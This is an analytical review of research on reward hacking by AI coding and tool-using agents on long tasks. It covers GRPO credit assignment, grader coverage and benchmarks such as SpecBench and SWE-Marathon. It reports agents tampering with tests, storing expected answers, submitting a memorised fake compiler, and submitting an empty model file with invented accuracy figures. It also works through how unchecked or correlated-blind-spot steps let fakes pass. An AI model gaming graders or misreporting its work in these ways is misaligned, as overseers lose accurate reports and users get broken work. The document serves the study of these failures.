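A limit on time or steps gives agents a reason to skip even work that can't affect the score. The 400-step database task has 200 steps that affect the score and 200 that leave no trace. Suppose the agent has time for exactly 400 steps, and each scored step has a 1% chance of failing. An honest agent has a 13% chance of passing every test. An agent that skips the other 200 steps could use the time to double-check every scored step. If that halves the failure rate per step, its chance of passing every test is 37%.

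The gap is 0.23, even though every step the grader scores is honest. The same strategy gives a gap of 0.04 in the 40-step version, where only ten steps leave no trace. With unlimited time, the honest agent could also double-check its work, and both gaps would disappear.

Such limits affect real training, as the time-outs in the Qwen runs showed. Mistakes also use up the budget faster. Wang, Wen and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

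Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat this as a case of the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 result that workers shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones. In Wang and Huang's model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, and the grader's reward adds weight to the aspects it covers. Suppose two aspects are equally valuable, the reward doubles the weight of one, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The agent then spends 80% of its effort on the rewarded aspect instead of 50%.

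They also argue that graders cover a smaller share of quality as agents get more tools. The number of possible interactions between tools grows with the square of the number of tools, while evaluation budgets grow more slowly. For example, if every pair of tools interacts and developers add five checks per tool, coverage falls from 91% with ten tools to 10% with 100. Their argument is the closest published counterpart to the claim that the checked share falls with task length, but it concerns the number of tools and assumes that interactions grow this fast instead of measuring their growth.

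Wang and Huang's model doesn't support their conclusion that reward hacking grows without limit. If the square-root example has 100 equally valuable aspects and the grader covers one, the agent gives each of the other 99 about 97% of the effort it deserves. When there were only two aspects, the uncovered one got 40%. The neglect is milder with 100 because the agent can move effort only to the one covered aspect, where returns diminish. It would get worse if the reward for the covered aspects rose as they became fewer. Wang and Huang also acknowledge that effort on a covered aspect can improve an uncovered one, as happens when parts of a program depend on one another.

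Shortcuts also take effort. For *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), researchers had five models play the word-guessing game Wordle on a computer that also held a file with the solution. They hid the file at six levels of difficulty, from plain view to encrypted and buried among many folders. The models cheated less as the file became harder to reach, and two of them cheated every time at the easiest level and never at the others. In a short game, a long search can easily take more effort than playing. But an agent that finds a way around the grader only has to search once, whereas the effort of honest work keeps growing with the length of the task.

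### When one exposure predicts another

The model assumes that each fake carries an independent risk of exposure. In practice, a grader that misses one invented result will probably miss others of the same kind. Suppose half of all tasks have a grader that never notices a certain fake, and the other half have one with a 0.4% chance of catching each instance. The average risk is still 0.2% per fake. At 100 steps, the faking agent's chance of success rises only from 0.79 to 0.80. At 1,000 steps, it rises from 0.13 to 0.48, because on half the tasks more fakes add no risk of exposure.

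Using several judges helps less than it seems to if they miss the same things. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine language models classifying 1,000 items provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared errors are more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. So when a developer uses one of its own models to grade another, the judge is more likely to accept a faked result that the agent would also accept.

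Honest failures can be correlated too. If some tasks are easy at every step and others are hard at every step, honest agents also complete more long tasks than you would expect from the average failure rate. Whether this makes up for the graders' shared blind spots depends on how often those blind spots occur on hard tasks. The worst case is a hard task whose grader misses the obvious fake.

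## How one score per episode reinforces unchecked steps

A reward of 1 for a 400-step episode shows that the final result passed, but not which steps made it pass. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on the problem and argues that it gets worse as episodes grow. An answer to an easy maths question takes about 500 tokens, while agents' episodes routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens over ten to a hundred or more turns. If an algorithm gives every token in an episode the same credit, a wrong tool call at turn 3 of a failed episode gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. In a successful episode, a faked step gets the same credit as the useful work.

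### How GRPO turns a score into an update

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, is a common way to make the kind of group comparison that the Qwen runs use. With outcome supervision, it works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at one task, and the grader gives each a single reward.
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the attempt's advantage.
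3. Every token the model wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, with a limit on how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability.

Suppose the database agent passes all 40 tests in an attempt where it ran one power-failure trial but reported ten. If some of the other attempts failed, this one gets a positive advantage. The update then makes the invented trial results more likely, along with the working index and the well-designed file format, because the same advantage applies to all of them.

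Versions of GRPO differ in how they treat attempts of different lengths. The original formula first averages over the tokens within each attempt, so a 100-step success and a 400-step success have the same total weight, and each token in the shorter one counts about four times as much. This further reinforces shortcuts that shorten an episode. *PrAg-PO* (2026) notes that most training libraries now average over all the tokens in the group instead, which removes this difference in token weight.

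### A lone success in a group of eight

Suppose eight attempts at a task are each scored 1 for success or 0 for failure, and only one succeeds, by taking a shortcut. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. (Some software calculates the standard deviation slightly differently, which gives +2.47.) If three honest attempts had also succeeded, the mean and the standard deviation would both be 0.5, so each success would get +1 and each failure −1.

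If a fraction p of the attempts in a group succeed, each success gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). The table applies this formula to a group of eight attempts, in which one succeeds by a shortcut and the other seven take no shortcut.

| Honest successes, out of seven | Advantage of the shortcut attempt | Average advantage of the honest attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.25 |
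| 3 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 6 | +0.38 | −0.05 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

Training therefore reinforces a successful shortcut most on tasks where honest work rarely succeeds, and not at all where honest work always succeeds. Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens this pattern, but subtracting the mean alone would still give a lone success 0.875 and each of four successes 0.5, a ratio of 1.75 instead of 2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also identifies questions that nearly all attempts get right, or nearly all get wrong, as a source of bias in GRPO. A lone success gets a higher value in a larger group, and the formula would give it +3.87 in a group of 16, the size the Qwen team used.

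But shortcuts can fail too, so the next table uses the invented failure rates from the two-risk model above, 1% for an honest step and 0.2% for a faked one. One of the eight attempts fakes its unchecked steps, and the other seven are honest.

| Task length (steps) | Average advantage of the fake when it succeeds | Average advantage of the fake overall | Groups with no training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
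| 10 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 47% |
| 100 | 1.21 | 0.80 | 1% |
| 200 | 1.94 | 1.14 | 13% |
| 400 | 2.53 | 1.07 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2.65 | 0.34 | 87% |

Training reinforces a successful fake more strongly as tasks get longer. But the average reinforcement across all fakes peaks between 200 and 400 steps and then falls, because most fakes fail on very long tasks, and a group in which every attempt fails has no effect on the model. At 1,000 steps, a faking agent is about 3,000 times as likely to succeed as an honest one, but training strengthens the habit of faking more slowly than at 100 steps. The ratio between the success rates is therefore a poor guide to how fast a shortcut spreads.

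### Steps that make no difference to the score

A habit reinforced in a single update may not grow over a whole training run. If inventing the trials doesn't affect the results of the 40 tests, agents will invent them about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, and the positive and negative updates will cancel on average. Training systematically strengthens a step only if the step raises the expected reward. Inventing the trials could do this by leaving more time for work the tests cover.

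The cancellation takes many episodes, though. Suppose that half of the eight attempts in each group skip the trials and that half of all attempts succeed. In one group, three of the four successes and one of the four failures might have skipped the trials, for a net push of +2 towards skipping. The next group might give −2. The total of these chance pushes typically grows with the square root of the number of groups, while a real effect grows in proportion to the number of groups. If attempts that skip succeed 52.5% of the time and the others 47.5%, the real effect overtakes the typical chance effect after roughly 50 groups, or 400 episodes. If the difference is half a percentage point instead of five, it takes about 5,000 groups, or 40,000 episodes, which is nearly 80 updates of the size the Qwen team used.

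Before that point, whether the model becomes more or less careful about unchecked steps depends largely on luck, and the reward doesn't correct it either way. So one score per episode can weaken honest habits even when dishonesty doesn't raise the score, but it doesn't do so consistently.

*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) may show useless steps building up in this way. It trained a small Qwen model on Sudoku puzzles that needed at least 15 actions, with a reward only for success at the end. Under GRPO, the agent took more and more unnecessary turns as training went on, while under the paper's own method it stayed close to the shortest solution. This fits the idea that GRPO gives credit to unnecessary turns in successful attempts. But agents may also take extra turns because they get lost on puzzles they go on to fail, so the result doesn't establish the cause.

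### Why long tasks also slow the learning of shortcuts

Groups in which every attempt fails can stall training, as Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues found in *h1* (2025) with a small Qwen model. They joined school-level maths questions into chains, with each answer feeding into the next question, and rewarded only the final answer. Before training, the model solved 3.57% of five-question chains. At that rate, about three-quarters of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. Training only on five-question chains brought no improvement on long chains, because too few attempts earned a reward.

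*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports that about 0.2% of attempts were usable for training when only the final outcome was rewarded, compared with around 95% under the paper's own method.

This protects against shortcuts that fail. But if one attempt in a group succeeds by cheating and all the honest attempts fail, the cheating attempt is the only success the model can learn from.

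Long episodes also reduce the number of updates a developer can run on a fixed number of tokens. At the 700,000 tokens per episode of the larger Qwen run, an update with 512 episodes uses about 360 million tokens. At 35,000 tokens per episode, the same total would be enough for 20 updates. Training on long tasks therefore provides fewer chances to strengthen any habit, good or bad.

The model must also find a shortcut before training can reinforce it. Suppose it tries a shortcut in one episode out of 10,000. Over 100 updates of 512 episodes, it has a 99% chance of trying the shortcut at least once. Over 20 updates, the chance is 64%. However, a longer episode gives the model more chances to find a shortcut. If the chance is constant per step, a model trained with the same compute on fewer, longer episodes will find shortcuts about as many times. A model that can work out where the grader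 is weak also depends less on luck.

Developers can keep honest success from becoming too rare by starting with short tasks. Motwani and colleagues trained their model first on single questions, then on chains of two, three, four and five. Its success rate on five-question chains rose from 3.57% to 9.82%. They also prove that, under their assumptions, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with chain length if the model trains only on full-length chains, but only polynomially if the chains lengthen in stages.

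Starting with short tasks should also reduce the incentive to take shortcuts, since honest attempts will succeed more often by the time the model reaches the long tasks. But this helps less if the short tasks have shortcuts of their own, because the model could learn to cheat on them and carry the habit into the long tasks.

### Longer tasks with the same decision rules

Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so the effect of length alone is hard to measure. Kim, Cho and colleagues separated length from other sources of difficulty in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (International Conference on Machine Learning, ICML, 2026). They built tasks that required the same decision rules and kind of reasoning but different numbers of actions. Their tests included Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation.

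Length alone made training severely unstable. The study attributes this to two problems. A longer task gives the agent more chances to go wrong, so it finds complete solutions less often, and it is harder to tell which earlier decisions led to success or failure. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a machine-written summary of the study, reports that training collapsed on the third and fourth levels of Sudoku puzzle, with 20 to 30 empty cells. Training on the first two levels was more stable.

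Kim and colleagues stabilised training by reducing the number of decisions in an episode. One method let the agent combine several actions into one, such as filling three cells in one turn. The other divided the puzzle into subgoals, such as completing one 3×3 box, and rewarded the agent for each. Models that trained with fewer decisions per episode also did better on tasks longer than any they had trained on. According to WisPaper, a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve some with 45.

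The study suggests that honest work becomes harder to learn as tasks lengthen, even when each decision stays equally difficult. In GRPO, that would give any shortcut that still worked a larger advantage. The study doesn't show that longer tasks cause cheating, because its puzzles leave little room for shortcuts. A program can check a finished Sudoku grid completely.

Combining actions makes credit assignment easier but adds no checks. If the database agent wrote its whole index in one action instead of 20, the grader would have no more information about the index. Subgoals add checks, but help only if those checks are good. A script that looked only for the digits 1 to 9 in each box would accept boxes that made the rest of the Sudoku impossible to complete. A check for a half-finished system that protects a database against power failure would be even harder to write.

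### Recovering step rewards from a total

In theory, a single score per episode can contain much of the information that step-by-step scores would. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcome supervision is statistically no harder than learning from process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps.

Their setting assumes that each step has a true reward and that the grader reports only the sum. The learner looks for a set of step rewards whose sums best match the reported totals, and then trains as if someone had measured those step rewards directly. The theorem limits how wrong this can make the estimated value of a strategy. Ignoring constants, the error is at most

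H<sup>3/2</sup> × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of scored episodes, N is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. C measures how well the data covers the strategy. It is how often the strategy reaches a situation and takes a given action there, divided by how often the model that produced the data does, for the situation and action where this ratio is largest.

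The result is surprising because errors in the step rewards can cancel out. If the learner values an early step 0.1 too high and a later step 0.1 too low, the total is still right. But when many episodes reach the same situation by different routes, the errors on those routes differ, and the same later steps can't cancel them all. So if the totals are accurate, the estimates for the separate parts of an episode must be nearly right too.

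Comparing whole episodes would give a much worse bound. If a new strategy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten independent choices, it is 1,024 times as likely to make all ten. For 100 choices, the factor is about 10<sup>30</sup>. The theorem uses only the factor for each separate choice, which is still 2.

Polynomial factors can still be large. To keep the error bound fixed, the number of episodes, n, must grow with the cube of the number of steps, H, so a task with ten times as many steps may need 1,000 times as many episodes. This is an upper limit, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could reduce it.

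Language agents also fit the assumptions poorly, because an agent's state normally includes the text of everything it has done so far. Two episodes that differ at step 3 therefore never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they discuss a related training method. If the state contains the whole sequence, covering single steps amounts to covering whole episodes, and the theorem's advantage disappears. Defining the state as the current files alone might avoid this, but the files may not show whether an earlier result was obtained honestly.

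For shortcuts, the most important assumption is that the reported total is the sum of the true rewards. Suppose the designer values each honest power-failure trial at 0.02, but the 40 tests don't measure it. The best fit to the scores then assigns each trial a value of zero, and more episodes would only make that estimate more precise. An agent that skips all ten trials loses no reward, though its work is worth 0.2 less to the designer. The theorem compares two ways of reporting the same true rewards, so it doesn't apply to a grader that leaves some of them out. Process supervision has the same problem if its checks also leave out the trials.

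### Better credit for the wrong score

More accurate credit assignment is also limited by the record of an episode, which may not be enough to show whether a step helped. Zhang proves that if the record omits something that affected both the agent's choice and the result, the same data can fit both an action that helped and one that did harm.

Meng and colleagues avoid this by testing individual actions. Their system returns to a saved point in an episode, restores the state of the tools, and tries both the action the agent chose and an alternative. The same model finishes both versions, and the difference in final score is an estimate of the chosen action's value. Replaying every decision would take too much compute, so the system predicts each action's value and uses a random sample of replays to correct the predictions.

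On two sets of questions that require evidence from several passages, this raised the share of fully correct answers by 4.19 and 3.86 percentage points over a method with the same access to replays. Most of the gain came from more complete evidence. Because the grader required every supporting passage, the replays could give credit for finding a missing one.

With the database grader, the same method would favour the shortcut. In the earlier example with a 400-step limit, skipping the untested half of the work left time to double-check the rest. Replaying that choice many times would give skipping a value of about +0.23, which accurately measures its effect on the score. Training with this method would therefore reinforce the shortcut more reliably than GRPO, which has to estimate the same effect from noisy totals.

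## Large programs and the limits of their tests

A training method reinforces whatever raises the score, however precisely it assigns credit. It therefore matters how much the gap between test scores and the quality of the work widens as programs grow. *SpecBench*, which researchers at the company Weco AI published in May 2026, measures this on 30 programs that coding agents build from a specification. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, with about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

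### Two sets of tests for each program

The agent receives a written specification, some skeleton code and a set of visible tests. Each visible test covers one feature, while the held-out tests mostly combine features. For a database queried in SQL, separate visible tests check that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might combine all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations to work, and the reference version passes both sets of tests.

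The researchers subtract the held-out pass rate from the visible one and call the difference the reward hacking gap. "Test gap" is a more neutral name, because a program can fail the held-out tests even if the agent that wrote it didn't cheat. The test gap differs from the reward gap between two models. If a poor program and a good one both pass every visible test, the poor one has a large test gap, but an agent rewarded on those tests earns the same reward for either program.

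| Size of reference version | Programs | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines | Held-out tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 | 20.0 |
| 10,000–25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The long programs have about nine times as much code as the short ones but the same number of visible tests, so test density falls about ninefold. At the extremes, the JSON parser has 45 visible tests for its 1,500 lines, or 30 per thousand, and the kernel has one for every 3,000 lines. (The paper's appendix lists 31 programs instead of 30, which barely changes the densities.)

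A single test of a compiler runs many of its parts, so test density isn't the same as the checked share. But as a program gains features, the number of possible interactions between them grows much faster, as with the tools in Wang and Huang's model. Visible tests that cover features one at a time therefore miss a growing number of interactions.

### How the gap grows with program size

The researchers made about 2,000 runs with three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source agent they paired with several other models. In most settings, the programs passed close to 100% of the visible tests. The 90th-percentile test gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. At that rate, it would be about 26 points higher for a program of 45,600 lines than for one of 5,100. The worst gap was 21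 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000, which means a program passed every visible test and no held-out ones.

Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R-squared of 0.21). The 2,000 runs cover only 30 programs, eight of them large, so one unusual program can move the result. Some programs also have very few tests. The SQL database has 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points.

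Because every group has about the same number of visible tests, the trend can't show whether the gap grows because tests are sparser or because large programs are harder to build. An experiment in the same paper helps separate the two explanations. Agents received extra visible tests that combined features, while the held-out tests stayed the same. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, a difference of about three held-out tests. It rose by 25 points on a C compiler and barely changed on several other programs. More tests seem to help only when the agent can already build what they require.

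### What longer search selects

Each agent in *SpecBench* works inside a search program that repeatedly prompts it for revisions and selects which version to develop further. The poor programs were probably not just unfinished drafts, because more rounds of revision did not close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the 90th-percentile gap often grew.

An earlier study by the same team, which the paper reprints, found that longer search had a larger effect. Agents tried to speed up 43 small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the program on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of a whole training run that used it. The share of tasks where the visible score improved exceeded the share where the hidden score improved by 26.4 percentage points after 10 rounds and by 57.8 after 100. The tasks stayed the same, so harder tasks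 can't explain the increase. But the comparison doesn't show that the agents were cheating, because an honest improvement to one small program may be too minor to speed up the whole training run.

The clearest cheating in the main study came from Codex on the C compiler. During the search, it wrote a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. But the search finally selected the 2,900-line fake mentioned earlier, which returned memorised answers and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

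The search ranked programs by their visible score, so it chose the fake compiler. Reinforcement learning on the same score would also favour the fake, giving it a reward of 0.97 and the real compiler 0.53. If the reward came from the held-out tests instead, the real compiler would get 0.43 and the fake would get 0. This is only one case, and the real compiler might have improved with more rounds.

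The search method in that run was AIDE, which Weco makes. *SpecBench* compares AIDE with two simpler methods, so Weco has an interest in the outcome. AIDE led to the highest held-out score when used with Codex but the largest gap when used with OpenCode, so the results don't consistently favour it.

### Failed integration or cheating

Deliberate exploits were rare among the programs the researchers inspected. A more common failure was building features separately, without the shared parts they needed to work together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from a joined table. The researchers say this wasn't deliberate reward hacking, but the 65-point gap still counts towards their measure of reward hacking.

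Weaker models had larger gaps on average, mainly because they passed fewer held-out tests. This would be expected if the gap mostly measures the ability to build a coherent program. Direct checks for cheating can show the opposite pattern. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an audit by Cursor in which newer, stronger models generally looked up published fixes more often.

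A gap between visible and held-out test scores can arise without cheating, as it did for a compiler built outside the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote this 186,000-line C compiler with human supervision, and developed it against a large public collection of C programs instead of Weco's tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of Weco's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the gap came from invalid C programs that the compiler accepted but should have rejected. The public collection contained only valid programs, so this flaw caused no test failures during development.

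This case also shows two problems with the benchmark. The visible tests for the C compiler cover ordinary language features, but 61 of the 299 held-out tests check that the program rejects invalid code, so the held-out set does more than combine features the agent could already test. Another 150 held-out tests came from the same public collection that Claude's compiler had been developed against. About half of the set therefore wasn't really held out for that compiler, and its true gap on unfamiliar tests may be larger than 14.5 points.

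Other studies treat a failed held-out test only as a reason to look more closely. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) state in *Countdown-Code* that passing visible tests but failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking, since ordinary bugs have the same effect. They had a second model check each solution for values copied from the tests or fixed answers that wouldn't work on other inputs. The model's labels agreed moderately to substantially with human labels.

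*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives a rough idea of how often each of the two explanations applies. It tested three coding agents on 145 short programming problems in a setting where cheating was easy. The results work out to nine solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Four were honest attempts, two were cheating, and three were in between. An in-between solution might solve small inputs properly but guess a fixed answer for large ones. Three other in-between solutions passed every test, including the held-out ones.

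Judging models found the cheats better than held-out tests did, and the best judge made no errors on these problems. But there were only 12 positive cases, and the judges read solutions to short puzzles, which contain far less code than an operating-system kernel. The proportions may also differ in *SpecBench*, because Gabor and colleagues held out a random sample of ordinary tests instead of writing harder ones that combine features.

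Programs written in good faith can also fail because the tests are unfair or the agent lacks information. OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, were broken. Some of its hidden tests checked for details that were missing from the instructions. Visible tests can supply such details. In an experiment in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents added a series of features to existing programs. Letting them see the tests for earlier features raised pass rates on the next feature by 4–5 points in the two models with clean comparisons. The visible tests helped agents avoid breaking old features and showed them the names and conventions that later tests required.

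The test gap can also miss bad work. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, as some broken compilers in *SpecBench* did. Code can pass hidden tests and still not be good enough to use. METR (2026) asked maintainers of software projects to review code changes that agents had written for another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't treat this as a fundamental limit on their ability.

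Running the same task repeatedly can also help distinguish accidents from the pursuit of a wrong goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into bias, meaning the same error on every run, and variance, meaning errors that differ between runs. Consistent pursuit of a wrong goal would appear as bias, and accidents mostly as variance. If an agent's database failed on different queries each time, carelessness would be a better explanation than a plan to satisfy only the visible tests. However, a model that doesn't know how to connect two features may fail the same way every time, so consistent errors don't prove that it is pursuing a wrong goal.

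### Cheating attempts on very long tasks

In SWE-Marathon, published in June 2026, Desai and colleagues looked for cheating in the transcripts instead of inferring it from scores. They tested 13 combinations of a model and an agent program on 20 tasks, with five attempts at each task, or 1,300 attempts in total. They estimate that the tasks would take a human expert between 40 and 400 hours. The median number of steps was 2,347, compared with 187 for the older benchmark SWE-bench. No combination solved as many as 30% of the tasks, although Vaughan (2026) notes that the model Kimi K3 had reached 42% by July.

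Most tasks give the agent visible tests, but hidden checks decide the reward. The hidden checks include test suites, comparisons with existing software, speed limits, and, for some applications, a second agent that tries the finished product in a browser. For those applications, the reward is the lower of the browser score and the score from the other tests.

Some of the checks are extensive. One task asks the agent to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many computers. The reference version has about 216,000 lines, and the grader runs about 3,600 tests. That is about 17 tests per thousand lines, more than the visible tests provide for the short programs in *SpecBench*. Another task compares 68,186 of the agent's results with those of an existing tool. So large programs can be densely tested, at least when existing software can supply the right answers, which it can't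 do for an original program.

A judging model read each transcript, the submitted work and the grader's output, and scored how suspicious the attempt was. It found that agents tried an exploit in 179 attempts (13.8%) and submitted one in 132 (10.2%). The exploits included tampering with the tests, secretly using forbidden software and storing expected answers. None of the 132 earned any reward.

GPT-5.5 submitted exploits in 26% of its attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, but Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5%. The models all worked on the same 20 tasks, so task length can't be the only thing that determines whether a model cheats. The agent program seems to matter too. In a closer analysis of failed attempts, GPT-5.5 had cheated in 57% of its failures with one agent program and 24% with another.

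That analysis covered 526 failures on ten of the tasks. A judging model attributed 41.6% to code that didn't work, 31.4% to running out of time and 15.4% to cheating. In the rest, the agent had stopped too early or tested its work poorly. Any clear sign of cheating put a failure in the cheating category, even if the agent had also written broken code. By this measure, most failures on these very long tasks didn't involve cheating, which supports the view that a low held-out score usually reflects a lack of ability.

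Exploit attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task. This is direct evidence that cheating can save effort on long tasks, which is an assumption of the argument about limited budgets. But all the tasks are long, and the paper doesn't break the figure down by length, so we can't tell whether the saving grows with task length. Some of the saving may also come from cheating agents giving up early while honest agents keep working on problems they can't solve.

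Before releasing the benchmark, its developers told agents to search for ways to cheat, and fixed 12 exploits the agents found. Many tasks also have checks that set the reward to zero if they detect tampering. However, Desai and colleagues classify an exploit as detected whenever it earned no reward, so the result doesn't show how many of the 132 set off these checks and how many failed the ordinary tests.

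The audit could also have missed successful cheating. It relied on one judging model, and an agent that fits its code to the visible tests without saying so may leave nothing suspicious in the transcript. If such a program also passed the hidden tests, the audit would count it as an honest success. Desai and colleagues therefore describe their cheating rates as lower bounds.

### From finished models to training

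Both studies examined finished models, so they show how those models handle long tasks and imperfect tests, but not whether long training tasks caused that behavior. GPT-5.5 might cheat more than Claude Opus 4.7 because of the length of its training tasks, the quality of its graders or something unrelated. To isolate the effect of length, a developer would have to train copies of one model on short and long tasks with similar graders.

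The visible tests in *SpecBench* are also a weaker grader than many developers use. If hidden tests determine the reward, fitting code to the visible ones may not increase it. *The Verification Horizon* provides some evidence of this. The Qwen team's automated review found signs of overfitting to visible tests in 30% of attempts on real training tasks. These attempts earned the reward 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts, which implies about 64% for the rest. On average, then, overfitting didn't go with higher reward, though it may not have caused the lower success rate, since agents may resort to it on tasks they find hard.

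SWE-Marathon's result is encouraging for developers who can build such careful checks, but a training run gives a model many more chances to find a weakness. Even if the 132 exploits were independent, the failure of all of them would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.2%. Suppose a model submitted exploits as often as the agents did here, and 1% of them worked. In 100 updates of 512 episodes each, it would submit about 5,200 exploits and earn reward for about 52. These successes would affect training most on tasks that honest attempts rarely complete, as the groups of eight attempts illustrated.

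Giving partial credit could reward exploits more often. Desai and colleagues also calculated partial scores from the share of tests each program passed, and found that agents whose final reward had been set to zero for cheating could still score highly on the remaining tests. A developer who used such scores as the reward would have to apply the cheating penalty to the whole score rather than count it as one failed test.

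## Longer chains and harder honest work

*SpecBench* doesn't separate the effects of program size, sparse tests and difficulty. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) varies task length and difficulty in separate comparisons. It detects cheating from logs of what agents did.

Thaman's tasks fall into four families: cleaning data and training a small model on it, searching logs for the cause of a fault, speeding up a slow program, and rebuilding a dataset from scattered files. Each family has six stages, which the paper calls steps, and a stage usually takes several tool calls. Thaman ran the stages separately and in chains of up to seven, in which each stage needs the output of earlier ones. In the log family, the agent first finds the period when something went wrong, then lists the affected requests, then looks up the data for each request. The grader recomputes the intermediate results,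 so an invented list fails even if its format is right.

Fixed rules flag an attempt if, for example, the agent edited the grading code, read an answer file left near the task, or made up the output of a stage it had skipped. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged attempts by hand and found three false alarms and no missed cases. A single flagged action marks a whole chain as cheating, whether or not it earned any credit.

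In one attempt, OpenAI's model o3 had to extract certain request numbers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. It found an index file that already contained the answers and copied them in two calls. The task description didn't mention the file, and ICML's plain-language summary of the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* describes such shortcuts as legitimate moves under the rules. DeepSeek-R1-Zero took a shortcut that is harder to excuse. It was supposed to train a model, but it saw that the checking script never opened the model file, so it submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

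### The rise at five stages

Thaman tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models rarely cheated in chains of one or two stages. The cheating rate rose moderately up to four stages, rose sharply to an average of 8.1% at five, and stayed roughly level at six and seven.

Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth stage being the first that depends on data the agents can't see. In the first four, they can check their own work, for instance by counting records. In the data family, the agent has to report how accurate its model is, and the grader compares that figure with the model's accuracy on hidden data, which an honest agent can only estimate.

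If this explanation is right, the jump doesn't show that unchecked steps encourage cheating, because the grader does check stage five. A stage that agents can't verify themselves raises the risk that honest work fails, but it doesn't lower the risk that cheating is caught. Agents may still have believed that nobody would check. R1-Zero apparently thought the visible script was the only check when it submitted the empty file, and the hidden recomputation caught it.

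The explanation also has problems. In the program-speed family, hidden tests begin at the third stage, yet Thaman reports the jump at five stages in all four families. Thaman also built chains from much smaller tasks, such as validating dates and comparing version numbers, where agents can check every answer. Cheating followed the same general trend in these chains, but averaged only 2.3% at five stages.

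Longer chains would produce more flagged attempts even if cheating were equally likely at every stage, because each stage is another chance to cheat. A constant 1.7% chance per stage would give rates of about 3% at two stages, 8% at five and 11% at seven. These rates climb steadily instead of jumping and then leveling off, but the samples are too small to distinguish the two patterns. Each model attempted five chains at each length, or 65 across all the models, so 8.1% is about five chains. If exactly five of the 65 involved cheating, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 17%. For a single model, one more cheating chain would raise the rate at that length by 20 percentage points.

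### Harder versions of the same stages

Compared with a two-stage chain, a five-stage chain has more work, more places to cheat and a different kind of grading. Thaman's other comparison changes fewer things at once. Every stage has a standard and a hard version, with the same interface and, by design, the same available exploits. The hard version has two to ten times as much data, awkward inputs, and tighter limits on time and memory. Honest agents that succeeded used a median of 12 tool calls on standard versions and 23 on hard ones.

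This makes the hard versions the cleanest test of whether longer tasks lead to more cheating because they are harder. The cheating rate rose in all 13 models, and the average doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. If longer tasks led to more cheating only because they offer new shortcuts, the rate should have stayed the same. The table shows seven of the models. Its last column gives the calculated rate for each model if it made 23 tool calls instead of 12 and its chance of cheating per call stayed constant.

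| Model | Standard version | Hard version | Hard version, if cheating per call stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
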